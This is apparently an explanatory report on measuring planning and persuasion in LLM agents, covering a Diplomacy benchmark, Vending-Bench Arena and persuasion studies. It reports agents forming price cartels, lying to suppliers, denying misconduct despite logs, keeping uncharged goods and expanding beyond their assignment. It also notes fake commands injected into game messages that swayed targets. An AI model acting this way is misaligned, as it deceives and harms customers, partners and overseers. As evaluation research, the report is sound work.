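### The Game Score

The harness condenses each game into one number:

Game Score = last year alive + supply centres + (final year − year of victory, for a winner only)

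The last year alive is the year of elimination or the final year, whichever comes first. Duffy and colleagues don't state how they count years, but their published averages, from 29.4 to 41.2, fit a count from 1900, in which 1925 is year 25. On that assumption, three games would score as follows:

| Outcome for France | Last year alive | Supply centres | Bonus for winning | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
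| Wins in 1915 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |
| Survives to the end of 1925 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 34 |
| Eliminated in 1912 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The first row is based on a literal reading of the formula, which counts a winner as alive until 1925 even though its game stopped in 1915. If the software instead used the year the game stopped, the same victory would score 43 (15 + 18 + 10), and so would every other win with 18 centres, however early. It is worth checking the published code before reusing the score.

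This score depends mostly on survival. France gets 28 points if it still has only its three original centres in 1925, close to the lowest average in the ranking. If it finishes with 17 centres it gets 42, one point less than if it wins in the last year. Yet the instructions for writing orders say that the goal is to control 18 centres and that "Nothing else will do." A model that follows them literally should gamble on victory, and whenever the gamble fails, it will score lower than a model that plays safe.

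An average score also doesn't show how a model plays. A model that wins in 1915 in half its games and is eliminated in 1915 in the other half averages 34 points, the same as a model that always survives with nine centres. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tuned a language model for Diplomacy without messages, also pits one agent against six copies of an opponent, but it reports each outcome separately. Against a pool of other Diplomacy programs, its agent won 22.3% of games, survived without winning in 50.3% and was defeated in 27.4%. An evaluator could publish these three rates next to the Game Score without running more games.

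In the 2025 ranking, o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6. Llama 3.3 70B came sixth with 38.1. The margins of error on the top six scores range from 2.5 to 3.7 points, so their order is uncertain. The top six are much more clearly separated from the bottom of the table, where Mistral-Small scored 31.1 and Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 29.4, each with a margin of about one point.

### How far the prompt moves the results

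Early in the project, models spent too many turns holding their positions. Duffy and colleagues responded with three increasingly forceful sets of instructions and measured how often Mistral-Small held:

| Instructions | Example of the wording | Share of orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Avoid passive hold moves" | 58.9% |
| Version 1: light aggression | "Support YOUR OWN attacks first" | 45.8% |
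| Version 2: risk-taking | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Version 3: openly offensive | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" | 24.1% |

The fall in holds mostly shows that Mistral-Small follows instructions, since the wording against holding got stronger with each version. The increase in victories is more impressive. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the baseline instructions and 9 of 10 with version 3, when it also captured nearly twice as many supply centres. With only ten games per version, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the win rate run from about 11% to 60% for the baseline and from 60% to 98% for version 3. If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time.

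More routine changes to the prompt also mattered. To test them, Duffy and colleagues replayed a single turn between 30 and 120 times instead of playing whole games, which took about one-eightieth as much text. They later used the same method to study persuasion. Devstral-Small wrote more successful orders when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list, and when it explained support orders with a dozen examples. Leaving out the record of earlier orders also helped, apparently because models tended to copy what they had done before. But that record also shows an agent who attacked whom, so removing it could make a betrayal harder to notice.

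### What the ranking means

Duffy and colleagues used the baseline instructions for the ranking because they wanted minimal guidance that would show how models play "out-of-the-box". But the baseline is not really neutral, because it already urges expansion and calls holds wasteful. Any prompt for a game like this has to say something about the goal, and models will differ in how much they read into it.

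Suppose, as a rough estimate, that Devstral-Small finishes with nine centres, for 34 points, whenever it fails to win. A win is worth at least 43 points, so six more wins in ten games would raise its average by at least 5.4 points. On these assumptions, rewriting this small model's instructions raises its score by more than the 3.1 points that separate o3, in first place, from Llama 3.3 70B, in sixth.

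Smaller models responded particularly strongly to the new instructions, so a table made with version 3 could show smaller gaps between large and small models, and perhaps a different order. The Diplomacy ranking is best read as a comparison under one set of instructions. It is evidence that o3 plays much better than Gemma 3 12B when both get the baseline prompt, but not that small models are incapable of playing well.

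Giving every model the same plain prompt shows what each one does when its user gives it little help. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator has to improve the prompt separately for each model, with equal effort on each. Otherwise, the model that the designers tuned their prompt on will have an advantage. The cheapest safeguard is to run the whole comparison under two quite different prompts and report which places in the ranking change. This costs another $15 per small model.

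The same caution applies to the personalities that viewers saw in June 2025. If a few lines of text can more than halve how often Mistral-Small holds, Claude's preference for peace may also come partly from the wording of its instructions. Running Claude with both the baseline and version 3 instructions would be a simple test.

### Scores for newer models

The models in the 2025 ranking are now more than a year old, and results for their successors are scarce. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists scores for 15 models, the newest from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast, both at 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. The lowest score is 31%.

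If these figures are sound, newer models had improved very little on o3 by the end of 2025. But CodeSOTA, which sells test environments to AI developers, doesn't explain what the percentages measure, who the opponents were, how many games each model played or what the prompt was. Changing the prompt alone had a large effect on Devstral-Small's results, so a two-point lead with no published method is not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro plays better than o3. The list has no 2026 models, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would play differently.

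## Measuring planning in simulated businesses that compete

A Diplomacy player can plan well and still lose because a neighbour attacks it. In Vending-Bench 2, a single agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco without rival agents and is scored by its bank balance after a simulated year. Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these agents in the same place, where they compete for customers.

Andon Labs designed the original test, *Vending-Bench*, around a simulated business in which each task is easy on its own. Petersson (2025) found that models could order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, but had trouble doing so for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered.

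### One agent, one machine, one year

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. It looks for wholesalers on the internet, bargains with them by email and has the goods sent to a storage room. It then has to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week.

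Andon Labs also runs real machines, seven of them according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), in the offices of AI and related companies. It used that experience to make the second version harder. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and then switch to a worse one. Honest suppliers also bargain. Deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. An agent therefore needs to line up a backup supplier and set aside some cash before anything goes wrong.

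The model gets tools for notes and reminders because it can't see the record of the whole simulated year at once. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the software trims older text once the record passes about 69,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

Andon Labs averages the final balance over five runs, or six for the models it added in late September 2026. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for one simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, so five runs with Astra cost about $4,050.

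### What rivals change

In the Arena, the agents each have their own machine at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent individually. The agents know that the others are AIs, but pseudonyms hide which models they are. An agent can also report a rival to the management. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the management accepted complaints in July 2026 but never acted on them.

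Small pricing mistakes matter much more when agents compete. An agent selling alone loses a few sales if it charges slightly too much. In the Arena, customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so an agent may lose nearly all of them by charging a cent more than its rival. It has to plan around prices that other agents can change overnight.

The same models also play alone, which gives a single-agent baseline. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the Arena against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, a fall of 27%. Grok 4.7's average fell by 25% and Opus 5.5's by 12%. Opus 5.5 may have handled its rivals better than the other two did, or its average may have fallen less just because it had the lowest solo average of the three.

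### Why the final balance is a weak measure of planning

Suppose two agents follow the same plan. Both keep their machines full, never forget an order and sell 5,000 drinks at $2.50. One pays $1.50 a bottle, while the other has bargained its supplier down to 75 cents. The first makes $5,000 before fees and the second makes $8,750. The $3,750 difference comes entirely from haggling and is about as large as the gap between Claude Opus 5 ($11,182) and GPT-5.5 ($7,524) on the solo leaderboard.

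Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Finding good suppliers and recognising bad ones are valuable business skills, but an agent can have both and still be poor at sequencing its actions over a year.

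Luck also affects the averages. Andon Labs reports a margin of plus or minus $2,094 for Opus 5's average and $373 for GPT-5.6 Terra's, which suggests that Opus 5's results varied much more between simulated years. With five runs, a single year that ends with nothing instead of $12,000 lowers the average by $2,400. Like the Diplomacy Game Score, the average doesn't show whether a model is always mediocre or occasionally fails badly, and only occasional failure suggests trouble recovering from setbacks. Publishing all five balances would help readers distinguish the two.

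The evaluator's settings can also change the balance. Opus 4.8 did so badly at its maximum reasoning effort that Andon Labs ran it again one level lower, and it earned much more. At maximum effort it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so the software condensed its record more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 lost more information as a result. In the original test, however, Petersson found no clear link between a model's breakdowns and when its memory filled up. The models and the software changed between the two tests, so both may be right. An evaluator could check by fixing the reasoning effort and varying only how much text the agent can hold.

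Long reasoning also costs the agent money, because the simulation charges $100 per million output tokens. Andon Labs says a year takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000, as much as many models have left at the end. GPT-6 Sol's real bill of $104 suggests that it wrote far fewer tokens.

In the Arena, an agent also profits from its rivals' mistakes. Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning" in its reasoning. Its rivals didn't have to plan anything to gain the customers it lost.

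### Four measures and one broken agreement

To measure planning more directly, an evaluator has to read the transcript. The price agreement of July 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own $2.15 floor by a cent, is a good episode to practise on. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and that it also lowered its price to $2.14 the following day. Sol then complained to the management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

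| Measure | What to count | In this episode |
|---|---|---|
| Plan stated against plan carried out | Steps in the agent's private notes or reasoning that it later takes, changes for a reason, or ignores | Sol proposed $2.15 and charged $2.14, which is a planning failure only if it privately meant to keep the agreement |
| Recovery after a setback | Simulated days until the agent responds sensibly, and until its income returns | Opus 5 responded within a day |
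| Goals dropped | Goals that disappear from notes and actions without a reason | Opus 5 gave up the price floor, but had a good reason |
| Time without useful action | Days on which the machine is empty or overpriced and the agent does nothing about it, and effort that changes nothing | Opus 5 lost one night of water sales; Sol complained to a management that never intervenes |

The first measure is particularly easy to get wrong in an arena, because a message to a rival is meant to persuade and may have little to do with the sender's plan. If Sol's reasoning before the offer shows that it already meant to undercut the others, it followed its plan exactly. If Sol thought of undercutting them only after they agreed, it revised its plan when it saw an opportunity. Someone who reads only the emails would record a broken plan in both cases.

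The last measure should be applied with some leniency. Sol couldn't have known that management would ignore its complaints, so making one was reasonable, though a tenth would be wasted effort.

Whether the undercut was a good plan depends on what the rivals do next. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day in total, always choose the cheapest seller and divide equally when prices are equal. At $2.15, each agent sells ten bottles at a profit of 65 cents each and makes $6.50 a day. When Sol undercuts the others by a cent, it sells all 30 at a profit of 64 cents each and makes $19.20. Once the others match its price, everyone makes $6.40 a day. Sol gains $12.70 on the first day and loses 10 cents a day afterwards, so it stays ahead for 127 days. But if the others retaliate until the price reaches $1.60, everyone makes $1 a day and Sol loses its gain in less than three days. An evaluator should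 credit Sol with foresight only if its reasoning shows that it considered retaliation.

Opus 4.8 would do much worse on these measures than Opus 5 did here. Besides refusing to lower its price for Coke, it often left its machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes with names such as biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE. Andon Labs saw these failures in different runs, but an evaluator could count all of them automatically. The amount of written planning would be a misleading score, as in the Village's scavenger hunt.

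### The Arena rounds of 2026

| Date | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement among all four |
| April | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 won |
| May | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 lost to both of the others |
| June | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 came last in five games and was the only model to propose price fixing |
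| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Balances of about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200; 2, 11 and 1 broken agreements |
| September | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | Averages of $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 over four games; no collusion |

The members of the February agreement priced standard items at $2.50 and water at $3, according to the website Claude World. Opus 4.6 noted approvingly that its coordination had worked. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

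Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the April result public in a post that Blockchain.News relays in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). He praised GPT-5.5 for winning with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but Andon Labs has since described GPT-5.5 similarly.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. These runs were in other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, not in Arena. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to form a cartel. But the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than double Opus 4.8's, so email volume doesn't explain the whole gap. With only 12 runs per model,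 chance could account for part of it.

Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average balance over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, which it played alone. Vending Times reported this figure as the highest average in the July Arena round against Sol and Kimi K3, an error that has persisted. Andon Labs' September post again presents it as a solo result. The July Arena balances come from the Japanese news site TechFeed, which puts Sol first and Opus 5 second. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also reports that Sol won. Opus 5 finished about $1,560 ahead of Sol when each played alone, but about $400 behind when they competed. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

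The biggest change in the September round was in how the agents behaved. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

Andon Labs also runs a real-world version, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own businesses and compete for profit. Eight of the businesses it lists, including Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142.

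### Is a cartel good planning or bad conduct?

To run a cartel, an agent has to predict what its rivals want, win their agreement, check that they keep to it and deter them from cheating. Opus 4.8 did all of this in one of its runs. It raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, confirmed the deal with both other parties and noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also frequently threatened agents with a price war if they departed from the agreed prices.

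Forming cartels is poor evidence of good planning. Fable 5 started every cartel in the June games but finished behind GPT-5.5, which never joined one. GPT-6 Sol did well in September without any cartels. These results don't show that cartels are unprofitable, because a stronger model may need them less. To measure what a cartel is worth, an evaluator would have to rerun the same models with messages switched off and compare the balances.

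Some misconduct directly increases a model's final balance. Early in one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which saved the model 35 cents on every soda it bought at that price. Its final balance is therefore partly a measure of how well it lied to suppliers.

Other misconduct, such as ignoring customers, hardly affects the balance, so it is easy to miss when looking only at balances. Over the six July games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game. If Opus 5 had paid as much as Sol, it would have finished with around $108 less per game and still been second.

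For both reasons, an evaluator should report conduct separately from planning rather than subtract one from the other to get a single score. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all runs, but without the number it made, we can't calculate a rate like the broken-promise percentages in Diplomacy. The number made matters because a model that refuses every deal can't break one. The evaluator should also record who broke each agreement first. When Opus 5 matched Sol's $2.14, it technically broke a deal that Sol had already broken. Joining a cartel harms customers, while betraying it harms the other members, so the evaluator should count the two separately.

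A usable conduct record would contain at least the following:

- Every agreement an agent proposes, accepts or refuses, with its terms and with whoever breaks it first. Opus 5.5's thirty or so rejections are informative only because Andon Labs looked for refusals as well as deals.
- The reasons for refusing. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it thought the rules might punish it, so it might accept if it thought nobody was checking.
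- Lies, under a rule that excludes honest mistakes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in view when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.
- Refunds owed as well as refunds paid, since an agent with few unhappy customers will pay little.
- Anything the agent does outside its assignment. Opus 5 set itself up as a wholesaler, offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and planned a second machine although its job was to run one.

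GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A test that looked only for cartels would have found no misconduct by the model.

Some evidence belongs in both records. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed it anyway. Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, and afterwards proposed price floors and a division of products. Researchers disagree about what such behaviour in a simulation implies for real businesses. An evaluator of planning doesn't need to settle that dispute to record, under "goals dropped", that both models abandoned a limit they had recognised.

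## Measuring persuasion of agents and of people

In the July 2026 vending simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol talked two rivals into a price floor and finished with the highest balance. The final balance doesn't show whether its messages helped, because it might have finished first without sending any. More generally, an agent may win an arena without persuading any of the others.

In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game between two language models that each see only part of the map, the models rarely persuaded each other. They sent 1,804 free-form messages but accepted only 1 of 14 peace proposals, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums. The three accepted ultimatums were the only victories won by talking an opponent into giving up.

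A low acceptance rate can reflect the payoffs as much as the persuader's skill. Peace gave each side one point and a win gave three, so if a loss scores nothing, a model that put its chance of winning above one in three was right to refuse peace.

### Before, after, and without the message

To measure persuasion, an evaluator has to follow the target, the agent or person whose belief or choice is at stake:

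1. Record the target's position before the persuader speaks. This can be a rating, a probability or the move it intends to make.
2. Let the persuader send its messages.
3. Record the position again in the same way.
4. Do the same with comparable targets who receive no persuasive message, and subtract their average change.

Suppose that targets rate a policy at 40 out of 100 before a message and 55 afterwards. If targets who don't receive the message also move from 40 to 43, the message accounts for 12 points rather than 15. Evaluators often skip this comparison, although it matters most in arenas, where other agents also talk to the target between the two ratings and the situation may change enough to change its mind anyway.

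A major advantage of testing agents rather than people is that a harness can restore the exact state of a game and run the same agent from that point with and without the message. The agent's answers will still vary, so both versions need many repetitions. People can't forget a conversation and start again, so researchers randomly assign them to different groups.

### One moment in Diplomacy, replayed

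Duffy and colleagues used their Diplomacy harness to build a position in 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The tested model played Turkey for one phase of negotiation and had to improve those relationships. Its instructions named a strategy and warned that the other powers would expect manipulation. Each strategy got 20 trials, and several models took turns as the persuader, but Mistral-Small played every target. (The paper's appendix makes the persuader France rather than Turkey, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.)

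Sincere apologies and lies got targets to drop the label "enemy" much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which had very little effect. Still, lies worked only 11% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini persuaded almost no one with these five strategies. Fake commands inserted into messages succeeded 31% of the time, though this reflects weak security more than persuasion.

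The published design has no condition in which Turkey stays silent, but the weak strategies partly serve as a control. If Mistral-Small often dropped the "enemy" label spontaneously, it would also have done so when Turkey appealed to fairness. Spontaneous changes therefore can't explain why apologies and lies succeeded more often, though they could explain the few successes of the other three strategies.

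The strategy names describe what the persuader was told to do, which may differ from what it did. For example, an agent told to apologise sincerely may invent the offence it apologises for. An evaluator should read a sample of the messages before attributing a difference in results to honesty or dishonesty.

The biggest limitation, as Duffy and colleagues acknowledge, is that persuasion was tested on only one target model, Mistral-Small. More trials would measure its response to apologies more precisely, but wouldn't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would respond. Susceptibility to apologies could be a quirk of Mistral-Small's training, and all of Turkey's opponents would share it because they were copies of that model. The ranking of persuaders might also change with a different target.

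Checking results with a second target is cheap, since Duffy and colleagues put the cost of replaying a moment 120 times at under $10. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) did this for two other persuasion tests in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ranked 15 models by how well they persuaded GPT-4.1-mini, then repeated part of each test with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.77 for one test and 0.83 for the other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings stayed mostly the same, but both tests asked for harmless persuasion, and neither target had been told that the persuader was its enemy.

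### Removing the talk

Another approach is to play the whole game without messages and see which models benefit. Duffy and colleagues did this with o3 and Kimi K2, the top two models in their ranking. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points of Game Score (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time). With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points (p = 0.79).

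Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's diplomacy held it back. It stayed on good terms with other powers even as its army grew, and may have been reluctant to take territory from them. If so, the better diplomat would gain less from talking, which would be an odd result for a persuasion test.

However, the fact that only one gap is statistically significant doesn't show that the two gaps differ. The p-values imply a standard error of about 1.3 points for the gap without messages and 2.4 for the gap with them. o3's lead changed by 2.45 points between the two conditions, with a standard error of about 2.8. If messages had no effect on its lead, a change at least this large would still occur nearly 40% of the time. Twenty games per model are too few to tell whether messages affect o3's lead.

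A larger experiment would still need each model's scores with and without messages, because the gap could narrow if messages lowered o3's score or raised Kimi K2's. It would also be better to silence only the tested model, since removing everyone's messages removes the rivals' persuasion, lies and joint planning too.

Diplomacy players can still communicate in "no press" games, which don't allow messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) points out that they can use their orders as signals. For example, a power can support a neighbour's unit without being asked, which is a fairly clear offer of friendship.

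#### Cicero

Cicero, Meta's specialised Diplomacy system, had already raised the question of whether a strong player needs to persuade. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three used ordinary language, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The random messages are a good control because the copies still exchange messages, but what they send is unrelated to the current game.

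Cicero evidently won through its moves rather than its messages. The best form of real communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games between Cicero and people they had recruited from Diplomacy forums. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so Cicero would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. It won 20, which is still clearly more.

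To measure persuasion in these games, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. Cicero's plans were already in its software. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the suggested move was in the target's final orders but not in the target's original plan. This test is stricter than a relationship label because it requires the target to act.

| Persuader | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
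|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Distrust may be part of the reason. The players knew a bot was in the game and got better at spotting it as they played. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although Cicero broke fewer of its commitments. A test that hid who was speaking might have found a smaller difference.

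The measure has no control, so it counts a target as persuaded even if the target arrived at the suggested move on its own. The software that extracted suggestions from the chat also missed 28% of the real cases of persuasion, and about 19% of the cases it flagged were wrong.

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Mistral-Small, so its weakness as a persuader is weak evidence about models from 2026. The method for measuring its persuasion is still useful, and any harness that already keeps a private diary could adopt it by collecting provisional orders before the talks begin.

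### A denial that outweighed the logs

Persuasion in the AI Village is seldom scored, but some of it is visible in the chat. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself away as a saboteur in a routine progress update during the Village's game of hidden egg references. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed at once and accused it.

Sonnet denied revealing anything. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. The two are in fact separate, but that didn't explain what had happened. Some agents then looked for the message and couldn't find it, and others began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5 had been right from the start, but it apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

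Opus 4.5 publicly changed its position, even though its original position was true according to the logs. This is better evidence of influence than most Village episodes provide. The denial may not have been the only cause, because the failed searches also gave the agents a reason to doubt. The episode also doesn't show that Sonnet was a skilled liar, since it may have believed its own denial.

An evaluator could turn this episode into an experiment by restoring the chat to the moment after the logs appeared. Each agent would privately estimate the probability that Sonnet had confessed. Sonnet would then confidently deny having confessed in some replays, deny it hesitantly in others, and say nothing in the rest. Another version could pin the original message to the top of the chat, to test whether agents stopped trusting the record or couldn't find it.

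### Persuading people

The best evidence on the persuasion of people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text, and rated it again. Most conversations lasted around 14 minutes. The software randomly assigned each person to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The control was needed because talking to someone, or answering the same question twice, might change a rating. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus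 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Came top in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and had about 8 paid hours to research them | 8.3 | 4.6 |
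| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI had a clear lead over every group, with no 95% interval reaching below 2.5 points. The 4.1-point gap comes only from the coaching experiment, and the same kind of calculation puts the gap for uncoached debaters at 6.0 points rather than 4.6. But the debaters' own improvement of about one point could easily be due to chance.

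The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and targets were poor at telling which claims were false.

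In arenas, the harness sets how often agents may speak and how long their messages can be. A cap on message length could remove most of one model's advantage over another, so evaluators should publish these limits and the amount each agent wrote alongside the scores.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The firm had raised money for this charity for seven years, so its canvassers were a reasonable human baseline. However, giving up part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than signing up for a monthly donation.

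Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after most of the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The Diplomacy experiment recorded relationships immediately after one round of talks, so it can't show whether the effect of Turkey's apology would have lasted until the next turn.

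The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them in a contest where speed mattered. The persuaders and their targets were strangers, and the targets were paid volunteers, so the results don't show that an AI would out-persuade a friend, a doctor or a salesperson speaking in person.

### Can models stand in for people?

Testing persuasion on models is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but few experiments have directly checked whether success with models predicts success with people. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested the same environmental messages on 1,129 American adults, a simulated copy of each adult, and 1,200 invented people. Language models played both simulated groups, working from a profile of the real person's traits for each copy.

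After an ordinary chat with a persuasive bot, support for climate policy rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the real people, 5 points among their simulated copies and 10 points among the invented people. The models got the direction right but exaggerated the effect three- to sevenfold.

There is no sign that the models showed which message worked best. If they had, a constant exaggeration wouldn't matter much. Doudkin and colleagues compared four persuasion strategies, and those that left the simulated people with the highest support for climate policy tended to leave the real people with the lowest (a correlation of −0.91). With only four strategies, this could be chance (p = 0.088), but it doesn't support choosing a strategy by testing it on models first.

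The team had chosen its strategies using 15,000 simulated interactions, and had dropped a strategy that relied on scientific information. Hackenburg and colleagues later told their AI persuaders to rely on information, because earlier research had found this the most effective way to change people's attitudes. The topics and models differed, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But a team that screens strategies on simulated people may discard one that would have worked on real people.

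Models are sometimes harder to persuade than people. In the Cicero games, people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people but only 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero. Human persuaders outperformed Cicero by about ten percentage points when the targets were people, but by less than two when the target was Cicero. Testing only on Cicero would have ranked the persuaders correctly but missed most of the difference between them. Because Cicero was too hard to persuade and the simulated Americans too easy, no single correction can convert a score against models into a score against people.

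*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated target that may be a better stand-in for people than a plain language model. It stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. In response to a deliberately naive persuader, a plain language model playing the target moved by +0.076, while the network target moved by −0.069. The choice of simulated target also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders. The network target scored higher for human-likeness, 81.3 against 64.7, but the judge was a language model.

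A more convincing check compares a target model with people whose minds are known to have changed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives language models real arguments from Change My View, an online forum where people mark the replies that changed their opinion, and compares the models' responses with those of the people. An evaluator could use this kind of data to screen target models before a test and reject any that are persuaded by arguments that did not persuade people.

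Automated persuasion tests don't predict one another well. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine of them on the same 15 models, and seven models came first in at least one. Among the eight tests that gave stable scores, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25 for all the models and zero for the five most capable. The tests therefore can't all be good predictors of how well the models would persuade people.

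Much of the disagreement comes from models that decline to persuade. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models in four of the five tests of honest persuasion. But it refused every game in which it had to trick a target into saying a code word, and nearly every request to play a con artist asking for donations. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company, raised money for Save the Children without refusing, but that cause was real and the instructions called for facts.

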